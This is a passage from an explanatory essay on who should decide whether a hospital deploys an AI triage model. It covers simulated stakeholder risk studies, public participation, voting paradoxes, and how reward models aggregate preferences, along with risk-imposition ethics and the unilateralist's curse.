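Yadav and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, list the groups that each system might affect. For the surgery assistant, these included surgeons, nurses, patients and family members. The researchers then wrote a short description of the system for each group, such as "surgeons using" the assistant, and reworded it in six ways. Another tool used a language model to select risks from a standard list for each wording. The researchers kept a risk for a group only if it appeared for every wording that had produced any risks. They counted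 a conflict whenever at least two groups differed on whether something was a risk.

| Use of AI | Simulated groups | Risks considered | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking transactions | 8 | 30 | 20 (66.7%) |
| Driving a car | 9 | 25 | 14 (56.0%) |
| Deciding on surgery | 9 | 47 | 10 (21.3%) |

These rates are hard to interpret, partly because one dissenting group is enough to count as a conflict. If nine groups each had a 10% chance of naming a risk, independently of the others, there would be a conflict 61% of the time, although any given pair would disagree only 18% of the time.

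The rule that a risk counts only if the model names it under all six wordings can also create conflicts by chance. Suppose the model names a risk for surgeons in 90% of wordings and does the same for patients. For each group, the risk will survive all six wordings only 53% of the time, so the groups will appear to disagree in about half of cases even though the model treats them identically. The rule can also hide disagreement, because groups count as agreeing when none of them keeps a risk. The low conflict rate for surgery therefore doesn't show that surgeons and patients mostly agree.

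The study's main limitation is that no surgeons, patients or drivers took part. It measured how a model's answers changed when the description mentioned a different group, so we don't know whether real people would disagree about the same things. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that simulated people may miss the complexity of real situations, and suggest adding feedback from real stakeholders.

The simulation could still help the board plan its interviews, because the system also generates reasons for each group's answers and looks for cases where two groups use the same consideration in opposite ways. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, one group might see no risk if a human always reviews the decision, while another sees a risk despite the review. The dispute about whether a busy nurse would overrule the triage model is similar. But a model has no information about what happened in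 the hospital's waiting room unless someone supplies it, and its answers can't show how much risk the hospital's patients are willing to accept.

### Objections to involving affected people

Critics of participation say that people who don't understand the science will make mistakes, and research on public risk perception shows that affected people can. Many Cumbrian farmers believed that the caesium on their land came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site with a history of accidents and secrecy. One noticed that steam from its cooling towers drifted towards the most contaminated hillsides. Government scientists said that the mix of caesium isotopes clearly pointed to Chernobyl.

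Neither account was quite right. Wynne reports that officials later attributed only about half of the caesium to Chernobyl, and the rest to other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and a 1957 fire at the Sellafield site. The farmers' theory and the scientists' confidence both deserved testing. The hospital should likewise check the patient panel's factual claims without requiring patients to prove them first.

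Participation also takes time and money. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, most of them Google staff, conclude from work in fields such as online safety that doing it well requires substantial investment and specialist skills (*Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, 2025). Patients may need interpreters, technical advice or money for travel, and the National Academies recommend paying for such help where people could not otherwise take part.

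A hospital can't do all this for every software update. It could work out a standard process with patients once, use it for similar systems, and save longer discussions for new or contentious ones. Leaving people out can be expensive too, as the abandoned bentonite experiment shows.

Interest groups may also capture the process. A developer might fund a patients' organisation that then praises its product, or a well-organised group might drown out people with less time. The Cumbrian farmers had money at stake, since they wanted to sell their lambs but also needed customers to trust the meat. People with such interests can still be accurate, but the board should choose the panel independently of the developer, ask participants to declare their interests and have analysts check important claims.

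Finally, the people who take part may not resemble those who don't. How much this matters depends on what the board wants from participants. One farmer who knows how penned sheep behave is enough to question an experiment. To find overlooked harms, the board needs people in unusual situations, and random selection may miss them. If a harm affects 5% of patients, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of them. The board should therefore seek out people such as wheelchair users and patients who need interpreters.

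But a panel chosen this way can't show how patients as a whole would weigh shorter waits against a higher risk for a minority. To learn that, the board needs a larger random sample, with enough people from the minority to report their answers separately. If most patients accept the model but most of those who speak little English reject it, an overall average would hide the disagreement.

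## Can voting rules settle what remains in dispute?

After sharing their evidence, the developer, the hospital and the patient panel may still want different things. A voting rule can turn their rankings or votes into a decision, but every rule can produce odd results. What the board puts to a vote, and who it allows to vote, can matter as much as the votes themselves. Social choice theory, the study of such rules, identifies these problems and shows which of them a board can avoid.

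### Ranking risks instead of estimating them

Ranking risks is easier than giving them probabilities. A patient may have no idea whether the chance of a missed stroke is 1% or 5%, but still know she wants the hospital to address missed strokes before leaked records. But her ranking doesn't show how much worse she thinks a missed stroke is, or whether she considers it more likely or only more serious.

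Suppose the hospital can afford to tackle only one of the triage model's risks this year, and the three parties rank them as follows.

| Party | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Data leaks | Dangerously low scores | Unfair treatment |
| Hospital | Dangerously low scores | Unfair treatment | Data leaks |
| Patient panel | Unfair treatment | Data leaks | Dangerously low scores |

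Two of the three parties rank data leaks above low scores, two rank low scores above unfair treatment, and two rank unfair treatment above data leaks. Whichever risk the board chooses, a majority would prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785, in which the majority's preferences are circular even though each party's ranking is consistent.

A cycle gives power to whoever sets the agenda. If the board first votes between data leaks and low scores, data leaks win but then lose to unfair treatment. In this example, the risk left out of the first vote always wins the second, so the chair can pick the winner by holding it back.

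Cycles may be uncommon. If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three risks at random, they would produce a cycle 5.6% of the time. But people don't rank risks at random, and a longer list of risks creates more opportunities for a cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with more than two options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking, including majority voting, can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. The table follows the version of the theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

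| Condition | What it requires | What becomes possible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works for any rankings people might have | Majority voting, if people's rankings are similar enough |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, never a cycle | Majority voting with occasional cycles, or a group whose members each have a veto |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks X above Y, so does the group | A fixed ranking that ignores what people want |
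| Non-dictatorship | No one person's preferences always prevail | A single decision-maker |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two | Points systems, such as the Borda count |

The theorem applies only when the board has at least three options, because two options can't form a cycle. The board might, for example, choose among deploying the model, rejecting it, and deploying it with a nurse checking every low score.

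The first condition is often the least harmful to give up. The three options run from lenient to strict: deploy freely, deploy with checks, reject. Suppose each party has a favourite and likes the others less the further they are from it on this scale. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins. If the developer wants to deploy freely, the hospital wants checks and the panel wants to reject the model, the majority vote selects deployment with checks.

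The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes helps people see their options on a common scale. But a patient who thinks hurried checks would only give false reassurance might rank them below both alternatives, so her preferences wouldn't fit the scale. Data leaks, low scores and unfair treatment have no obvious order.

If the board gives up independence, it can use more of each ranking. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. It always produces a ranking, though the ranking may contain ties. In the cycle above, every risk gets three points, so the board would still need another way to choose.

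Another response is to have the parties score each risk from 0 to 10 rather than only rank them. Arrow's theorem assumes that nobody can compare the strength of different people's preferences. The board could add up the scores, but it would have to assume that a developer's 8 means the same as a patient's.

### Voting on the reasons or on the result

A board that has to justify its decisions might also put its reasons to a vote. Suppose it will refuse the model only if harm is both likely and serious, and it asks the developer, the hospital and the model's users to judge each point.

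| Party | Is harm likely? | Would it be serious? | Refuse the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | No |
| Hospital | Yes | No | No |
| Users | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities judge that harm is likely and that it would be serious, which under the board's rule means refusing the model. Yet a majority also favours deployment. None of the parties has contradicted itself, but the board can't accept all three majority verdicts without breaking its rule.

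Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) call it the discursive dilemma and show that it can arise even when everyone agrees on the conclusion. In their example, three employees will give up a pay rise to buy a safety device only if they believe that the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these points, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise, even though a majority accepts each point.

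The board could vote on the reasons and let them determine the result, or vote only on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calls these the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures. Voting on the reasons gives the board a consistent explanation that patients can challenge, while voting only on the result ensures that the board does what most of the parties want.

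The two procedures also lead to different mistakes. Suppose both questions have a right answer and each party gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If harm really is likely and serious, the board refuses the model 61% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 49% when it votes on the result. If harm is neither likely nor serious, the board wrongly refuses the model 4.7% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 2.3% when it votes on the result. A board that fears injuries more than delays therefore has some grounds for voting on the reasons, though whether harm is serious is partly a value judgment and may have no right answer.

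But voting on the reasons makes cheating easier. If the developer cares only about getting its model deployed, it can say that harm wouldn't be serious. Only the users would then call the harm serious, and the board would deploy the model. When the board votes only on the result, the developer gains nothing by lying, because its honest vote is already for deployment.

List and Pettit proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. They asked for a rule that accepts any consistent set of individual judgments, treats all people alike and treats all questions alike. No such rule can guarantee group judgments that are complete, consistent and include everything that follows from them. As with Arrow's theorem, a group has to give something up:

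- It can encourage members to converge until their views line up along a single scale. If the hospital came to think that harm was unlikely as well as minor, the majority verdicts would be consistent and the board would deploy.
- It can let one person or body decide, at least when the votes conflict.
- It can settle some questions first and deduce the rest, as premise-based voting does.
- It can adopt only judgments with very strong support. With three linked questions, the support must exceed two-thirds, so three parties would have to be unanimous. In the example, the board would reach no verdict on any of the three questions.

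### Agreement for opposite reasons

Even unanimous approval can be misleading. Suppose the hospital's managers support the triage model because they expect to employ fewer nurses in the waiting room, while the nurses support it because they expect to keep all their colleagues and gain a second check on their assessments. Both groups vote to deploy, but at least one of them is wrong about staffing.

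In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) gives a similar example. Everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope it will end their traditional way of life, while the others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. The two groups agree on the bridge only because they disagree about both what it will do and what would be good. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity" and argues that it gives an outside body no reason to fund the bridge.

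Suppose the value of a contract between the hospital and the developer depends on whether emergency arrivals rise or fall next year. If arrivals rise, one party gains $100,000 and the other loses $120,000. If they fall, the results are reversed. Each party thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be the one to gain.

| Party | Arrivals rise | Arrivals fall | What the party expects |
|---|---|---|---|
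| Hospital | +10 | −12 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Developer | −12 | +10 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = +5.6 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | |

Both parties would sign, although together they are certain to lose 2. The contract is a bet, and they accept it because at least one of them is badly wrong about arrivals.

This creates a problem for a board that combines beliefs and values separately, for example by pooling the parties' probabilities and then weighing their gains and losses. With equal weights, the board would give each case a 50% chance, calculate a total of −2 and reject a contract that both parties want. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that such conflicts are unavoidable unless the group takes its beliefs from a single member. They required the group's beliefs to depend only on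 its members' beliefs, and the group's values only on its members' values. The group also had to accept any belief that all its members shared, and never choose an option when everyone preferred another.

Even copying one party's beliefs may not be enough. If the board adopted the hospital's 80% but counted both parties' money equally, it would still expect to lose 2. To approve the contract, it would also have to give the hospital's gains and losses more than about 58% of the weight.

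The board can avoid the conflict by no longer treating every unanimous preference as binding. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate why with a duel in which each man is sure he will win. Both want to fight, but their agreement is no reason for society to approve. They propose that unanimity should bind a group only when its members agree on the probabilities that matter to the choice. In that case, if everyone is indifferent between two options, the group must be too. They proved that a group whose choices maximise expected value meets this condition exactly when its probabilities are a weighted sum of its members' probabilities and its values a weighted sum of their values. The board could therefore pool beliefs and values separately after all, and reject the contract.

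*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) later proposed counting a unanimous preference only if some shared belief could justify the choice for everyone. In the example, the hospital gains on average only if the chance of a rise is above 54.5%, and the developer only if it is below 45.5%. No single probability suits both, so the contract fails the test. An ordinary sale can pass, because a buyer who wants the software and a seller who wants the money may both gain without disagreeing about the future.

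Shared probabilities can also mislead if people have private information. Mongin imagines two people who each draw a ball from the same urn, put it back and keep its colour to themselves. Suppose 10% of the balls are white. Anyone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would have to draw one as well. If both say 10%, the average of their estimates is also 10%, but an observer who knows the set-up can deduce that both drew white, so the total is certainly even.

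*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the 2004 remedy can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that its members would all abandon if they shared what they knew. The hospital can reduce this danger by holding the discussion before the vote. According to Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), a group that must also update its beliefs correctly on new evidence has to combine its members' beliefs geometrically, as the logarithmic pool does, while still combining their values linearly.

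### Who votes, and how honestly

Each role had one vote on whether harm was likely and serious, so the developer and the hospital together held a majority, although both might profit from the contract. If the board split the users into nurses and patients, and both groups still thought harm was likely and serious, the vote on the result would be tied 2–2. If it also gave patients' families a vote and they agreed, refusal would win 3–2, even though nobody had changed their mind.

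Giving each person a vote instead avoids arguments about how to divide the roles, but the patients could easily outnumber everyone else, and the developer could gain votes by sending more engineers. Whichever method the board chooses, it should fix the list of voters before anyone knows how they will vote, though who deserves a vote is a separate moral question.

Voters may also misrepresent their preferences. Suppose five representatives use the Borda count, with two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Three of them prefer deploying with checks, then deploying freely, then rejecting the model. The other two also like rejection least, but prefer deploying freely to deploying with checks. If everyone votes honestly, deploying with checks wins by eight points to seven. But if the two rank it last, below rejection, it gets only six points and deploying freely wins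 with seven.

Another points system won't remove every such opportunity. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s that, when three or more outcomes are possible and the rule doesn't use chance, either one voter can dictate the result or someone can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Dishonest voters need some idea of how others will vote, so secret ballots may help, but a developer that has spent weeks in discussion with the patient panel can probably predict its votes anyway.

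Near-identical versions of an option can distort the result even when everyone votes honestly. Suppose three of the five representatives prefer rejecting the model and two prefer deploying it, so rejection wins 3–2. Someone divides deployment into "deploy in March" and "deploy in April", and everyone slightly prefers March. Under the Borda count, rejection now gets six points, March seven and April two, so the hospital deploys in March. The board should therefore merge near-identical options before a vote, or use a rule that they can't affect.

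### Voting rules inside AI systems

Developers already combine people's preferences when they train language models, often without thinking of it as a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices how to score new answers. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If people disagree, the scores have to favour some people's preferences over others'.

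In 2024, Conitzer and colleagues' *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* argued that developers should decide deliberately who gives feedback, what kind to collect and how to combine it. It was a position paper and did not test a method, but researchers have since worked out what some existing methods do.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard way of training a reward model amounts to a Borda count, at least with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer. An answer scores well if people usually prefer it to the alternatives, so an inoffensive answer can beat one that many people love and others hate. When people disagree about which of two answers is better, many developers keep only the majority's choice before training. The result is then Copeland's rule, which counts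 how many head-to-head contests each answer wins and ignores the size of each majority.

Because of this link with the Borda count, reward models are also vulnerable to near-copies. A language model may phrase the same answer in dozens of ways, and these versions can change the scores of other answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, though someone still has to decide when two answers count as similar.

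Unlike ordinary voting rules, real reward models can also score one answer above another that everyone preferred. This can happen because they have to apply what they have learned to new answers, so they can't score every answer separately. Unanimity is rare, but a method that can override it may also mishandle weaker agreement.

A more basic limit is that a single comparison from each person doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. If answers A and B each get half the votes, perhaps nobody cares, or perhaps two groups are bitterly opposed. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. A hospital board faces the same ambiguity in a close vote, but can resolve it more easily by asking people how much the result matters to them.

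Halpern and colleagues also discuss choosing at random among options in a cycle, with probabilities set so that no other option or mix of options beats the random choice on average. In the hospital's cycle of three risks, each risk would have a one-third chance of being chosen. The resulting variety may suit a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but a hospital would find it harder to tell an injured patient that it had chosen at random.

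### Statements that opposing groups accept

Some methods look for proposals that both sides of a dispute support, instead of the proposal with the most votes. One is Polis, an online tool that Taiwan has used to consult the public on policy. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* (2021), the software groups people with similar voting patterns. It then scores each statement by multiplying together the share of each group that agrees with it, after adjusting slightly for groups with few votes.

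Suppose the tool finds two opinion groups among the hospital's staff and patients, one with 80 people and one with 20. In the large group, 90% support the statement "Deploy the model now", as do 30% of the small one. "Deploy it only with interpreters on every shift" has 60% support in both. The first statement wins an ordinary count by 78 votes to 60. But its Polis score is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the second statement's is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so Polis ranks the compromise higher.

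The result depends on how the software divides people into groups. If it split the larger group into two with identical views, the first statement's score would fall to 0.243 and the second's to 0.216, so the first would now rank higher. The software also groups people by how they vote rather than by role, so patients could be spread across both groups, and a statement could rank highly without the support of those most exposed to harm.

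Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a language model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned the statements with enough support across the opinion groups into training principles. The resulting model showed less social bias on one test than a model trained on Anthropic's own principles, and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Public votes can therefore produce usable principles, but the participants weren't voting on whether to deploy the model.

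Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts compromise statements for groups. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Members of a small group each wrote an opinion on a public question. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method. This voting rule produces a winner even when majorities form a cycle, and adding exact copies of an option doesn't sway the result. Participants then ranked the leading drafts themselves and criticised the winner, and the system wrote a revised version.

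Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and outside judges also rated them more highly. Group members' views often moved closer together, and the most successful statements included minority views while respecting the majority's position. But 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators weren't professionals. Participants exchanged written comments through the machine instead of talking to each other.

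For the triage model, the machine's main weakness is that it doesn't check facts. If the developer, the hospital and the patients all wrongly believed that nurses catch most incorrect scores, the machine could write a clear but false statement that they all endorsed. It could also find wording vague enough for everyone to accept. All three would probably agree that the hospital should deploy the model "only when it is safe", but the board still wouldn't know whether a 5% risk of serious injury is safe enough.

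### Keeping dissent visible

A vote reduces many opinions to one result and can discard the reasons of those who lost. In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) argue that this loss harms accuracy as well as fairness. For example, when people label online posts as hateful or harmless, developers often keep only the majority's label. The minority may include the people who know the most about the language used in the posts. Some of the resulting systems have wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic or failed to recognise homophobic abuse.

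Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement matters for factual questions as well as for questions of taste or values, though many researchers assume that factual disagreement is just error. If well-informed people disagree about whether a system is reliable, that is a reason to be less confident in it. A 2–1 vote for the triage model should therefore leave the board less sure that the model is safe than a 3–0 vote would, even though both lead to deployment. Disagreement also encourages each side to look for evidence and to test the other's claims.

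They also argue that a conclusion is better supported when people reach it by different routes. If the developer relies on test results and the nurses on a silent trial, their agreement is stronger evidence than either source alone. Mongin's warning about people who agree for different reasons applies when those reasons cannot all be true. If managers expect fewer nurses and the nurses expect no cuts, for example, their agreement adds no support.

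Keeping dissent has drawbacks. Discussion among people with different backgrounds can be slow and tense, and Fazelpour and Fleisher accept that not every disagreement is relevant. The board also has to decide, however many objections it records. But adding each party's vote and reasons to the record of their estimates takes little work. If the patient panel votes against the model because of the danger to patients who speak little English, the hospital can track those patients separately from the first day.

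## Whose judgment ought to decide whether a system is deployed?

The board can't use a voting rule to determine who should have a vote on the triage model. Whatever the law now requires, four groups have a plausible claim to decide whether the model is deployed: the people who know most about the risk, the people who would suffer the harm, the people who would have to answer for it, and a public authority acting for everyone. Each claim has a serious weakness, so it may be better to give different parts of the decision to different people.

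### Those who know most

Plato argued that people who need governing should go to someone able to govern, just as a sick man goes to a physician. On this view, the hospital should leave the decision to whoever can best predict how the triage model will behave. Better predictions prevent injuries, and a patient gains little from a vote that leads to a worse decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a central defence of democracy against Plato relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows how a large group of moderately reliable people can outdo an expert. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But patients who have all heard the same rumour don't judge independently, and many may do worse than chance on a technical question.

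Medicine itself provides a better reply to Plato. A surgeon usually knows more than her patient about an operation, yet the patient can refuse it, because knowing the odds doesn't give the surgeon authority over someone else's body.

Experts can also be wrong about the odds. Hansson (2004) argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that for everyone else, the possibility of expert error may be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a panel puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the panel has misunderstood the system and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the panel's estimate. A patient can therefore reasonably doubt the developer's 1% estimate without having a better one.

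### Those who bear the harm

According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. It seems unfair to make people live with the consequences of a choice that others made without them. People who might get hurt also have a strong reason to look for dangers that others have missed.

But it is hard to say who counts as affected, because that depends on what the board decides, which in turn depends on who takes part in the decision. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin proposes including everyone whom any possible decision could affect. For the triage model, this might mean anyone who could ever fall ill in the city, as well as the patients of other hospitals that might copy the decision. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts Goodin's reading as the only coherent one, but points out that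 the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of marking out who should vote. If people are entitled to a say because of their interests, it is also unclear why everyone's vote should count equally, since someone who needs emergency care every month has more at stake than someone who needs it once a decade.

A strong interest in a decision doesn't always justify a vote on it. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) repeats the philosopher Robert Nozick's example of a rejected suitor, who may be heartbroken but has no say in whom the other person marries. Similarly, the triage model's developer loses a sale if the hospital turns the model down, but that doesn't entitle the developer to vote on the purchase. The chapter concludes that no general rule can say who should decide, because the answer depends on the values at stake and on what is practical. Knowing who is affected is often more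 useful for working out how to decide than who should decide, since decision-makers can take someone's interests into account without giving that person a vote.

### When may someone impose a risk?

People usually accept higher risks when they choose them. *Toward a Responsibility-Catering Prioritarian Ethical Theory of Risk* therefore follows the philosopher Carl Cranor in distinguishing the risks people take from those others impose on them. Someone who accepts the risk of climbing a mountain hasn't agreed to the same level of risk from a hospital's software.

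Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, and asks when other considerations override it. If imposing a risk required everyone's consent, any resident could stop all driving in a town, and any neighbour could forbid a coal fire. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". If each of 1,000 patients independently had a 1% chance of refusing the triage model, the chance that nobody refused would be about 1 in 23,000.

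Vetoes can also conflict. In an example from *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, driving slightly increases the danger to a pedestrian, while staying at home slightly increases the chance that the floor will collapse on the neighbour downstairs. The driver must do one or the other, so the pedestrian and the neighbour can't both have a veto. The hospital may be in the same position, because using the triage model could endanger patients who describe their pain poorly, while rejecting it would leave other patients at risk of being overlooked by a tired nurse.

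Instead of asking for consent, a hospital could add up everyone's risks and benefits. Hansson objects that this ignores who bears the risk. He imagines a gas leak at a factory. A repairman can stop it, but he would have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Alternatively, the factory can release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to 10. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman because it would be unfair to him. Many people would think fairness doesn't justify about nine more expected deaths, but the example shows why a lower total doesn't settle the question.

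Hansson looks for a rule between these extremes. If a risk always had to benefit the person exposed to it, strangers couldn't drive near her home. If people could exchange only identical risks, drivers could accept each other's cars, but someone living near one factory couldn't accept its fumes in return for goods from another. If a system of risks only had to make everyone slightly better off, a privileged class could leave nearly all the dangerous work to a poorer one. Hansson therefore proposes that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an "equitable social system" of risk-taking that leaves her better off.

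This rule would probably count against a triage model that reduced serious injuries across the department but increased them among patients who speak little English. If the hospital added interpreters and injuries among these patients fell too, the rule might allow deployment without each patient's consent.

Hansson calls his rule preliminary, and much depends on what counts as "equitable" and where a "system" ends. A hospital could claim that a patient harmed by its triage model benefits from its operating theatres, an argument that would excuse almost anything. *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors* uses a more practical version, seven questions that Hansson developed with Hélène Hermansson. The first two ask how much the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, and whether the distribution of risks and benefits is fair. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy,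 and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, tries instead to save the right against risk by redefining risk to depend on both probability and how abnormal events would have to be for the harm to occur.

### Those who answer for it

People can disagree about deployment even when they agree on every probability. Suppose a system will bring benefits worth 20 and, if it fails, cause harm worth 200. The developer receives half the benefits but bears only 10 of the harm. If the chance of failure is p, the developer's expected gain is 10 − 10p, which is positive at any probability below 100%. Society's expected gain is 20 − 200p, which is positive only below 10%. At a 50% chance of failure, the developer has an expected gain of 5, while society has an expected loss of 80.

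The table divides the remaining benefits and harm between a hospital and its patients.

| Party | Benefit | Harm if the system fails | Gains if the chance of failure is below | Expected gain at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 10 | 10 | 100% | +9.5 |
| Hospital | 6 | 40 | 15% | +4 |
| Patients | 4 | 150 | 2.7% | −3.5 |
| Everyone | 20 | 200 | 10% | +10 |

At a 5% chance of failure, the system is worth having overall, but it leaves the patients worse off. With sole authority, the developer would deploy systems that are far too dangerous, and the patients would refuse some that do more good than harm. At 5%, the developer and the hospital could pay the patients 5, which would leave all three better off. But money is a poor substitute for a life, and a payment to patients in general may not reach the ones who get hurt.

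Making the developer liable for the harm would also change its incentives. If it had to pay for all 200 but still received only half the benefits, it would deploy only if the probability of harm were below 5%, and would turn down some systems that benefit society. To have the same threshold as society, it would have to pay for half the harm, or 100. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so if it would go bankrupt after paying 50, it would have a reason to deploy at any probability below 20%.

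Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025), in *Ethical risk for AI*, distinguish between having a duty to pay compensation, having a duty to explain a decision, and deserving blame. A robotaxi developer whose car hits a pedestrian always owes an explanation, but it deserves blame only if it could have foreseen the accident and had an effective way to prevent it. These duties give developers a reason to be careful, but an explanation after the accident does little to help the pedestrian.

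### Power over other people's risks

Douglas and colleagues apply Hansson's three roles (deciding about a risk, benefiting from it and bearing it) to AI systems, to identify who depends on whom. In the table, A, B and C stand for different parties.

| Relationship | Decides | Benefits | Bears the risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalist | A | B | B | A robotaxi developer (A) and its passengers (B) |
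| Guarantor | A | B | A | Microsoft (A) promising to pay the copyright costs of people who use its AI tools (B) |
| Externality | A | A | B | The developer of an AI that designs surgical tools (A) and the worker who 3D-prints them (B) |
| Adjudicatory | A | B | C | A regulator (A), a developer (B) and the public (C) |

The third relationship creates a moral hazard, because the decision-maker takes more risks when others bear them. The MIT-led panel found that the people most vulnerable to AI's risks have little responsibility for addressing them, which suggests that this relationship is common.

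Depending on someone isn't always objectionable. In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the problem is domination, which arises when the decision-maker has more power and the people exposed can't limit or control how it uses that power. They begin with the trials of self-driving taxis in Chandler, Arizona, where some residents threw rocks at the cars and slashed their tyres. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian can do little except campaign for a ban, so Douglas and colleagues consider only the pedestrian dominated.

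A patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency department is more like the pedestrian. The hospital can't ask for her consent, but it can limit its own power over her. It could publish the conditions under which it will switch the triage model off, and let patients' representatives enforce them. These limits would matter even if the model never injured anyone, because a person can be at someone else's mercy without coming to harm. Douglas and colleagues think that developers' ethical duties can also prevent domination, but those duties limit power only weakly if nobody enforces them.

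A public authority can enforce such limits. It neither profits from the model nor is a patient affected by it, and it can compare many systems and order hospitals to stop using one. It also has a better claim than a company to decide for people who never agreed to deal with that company. But the developer and the public both depend on the authority, so it could dominate them too. It may know only what the developer tells it, or grow too close to the industry. Officials may also be too strict, like hospital managers who fear blame.

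### The unilateralist's curse

Sometimes any one of several organisations can make a decision that affects everyone. Suppose five developers have each built a model that could help scientists to design vaccines or criminals to design viruses. If one developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), anyone can copy them and nobody can take them back, so the other four developers' caution makes no difference.

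Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this arrangement leads to too many releases, even if everyone wants only what is best for society. In their model, each actor's estimate of a release's value is the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so that the release would do harm, and the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. An actor will wrongly consider the release worthwhile if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is:

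1 − (1 − 0.16)^N

The chance that at least one actor deploys the system is 58% with five actors and 82% with ten. The decision falls to whoever has the most optimistic estimate, even though nobody in the model is reckless or biased.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so earlier but hadn't. Austin reportedly thought the rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

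Vetoes have the opposite effect. If a release is worth +1 and any of five actors can block it, at least one will wrongly do so 58% of the time. A rule that let any affected group reject the triage model would therefore reject it too often, even if all the groups were judging the common good.

One remedy Bostrom and colleagues suggest is for the actors to share their evidence before deciding, but this takes time, may not produce agreement, and is dangerous if the information could help someone do harm. Another is for each actor to require a higher estimated value before acting. Suppose four actors release a model only if they estimate its value at more than 1, instead of more than zero. The chance that a release worth −1 goes ahead falls from about 50% to 9%, while one worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time. But each actor needs to know roughly how many others there are, because a developer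 that used this higher threshold when it was alone would miss half of the releases worth +1.

The actors could also leave the decision to one person, an existing institution or a majority vote. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, letting the tallest person decide reduces the chance of a wrong release from 58% to 16%, even if that person's judgment is no better than the others'. A majority vote among all five reduces it to 3%. But if all five rely on the same faulty test, their errors aren't independent, and a vote may help very little.

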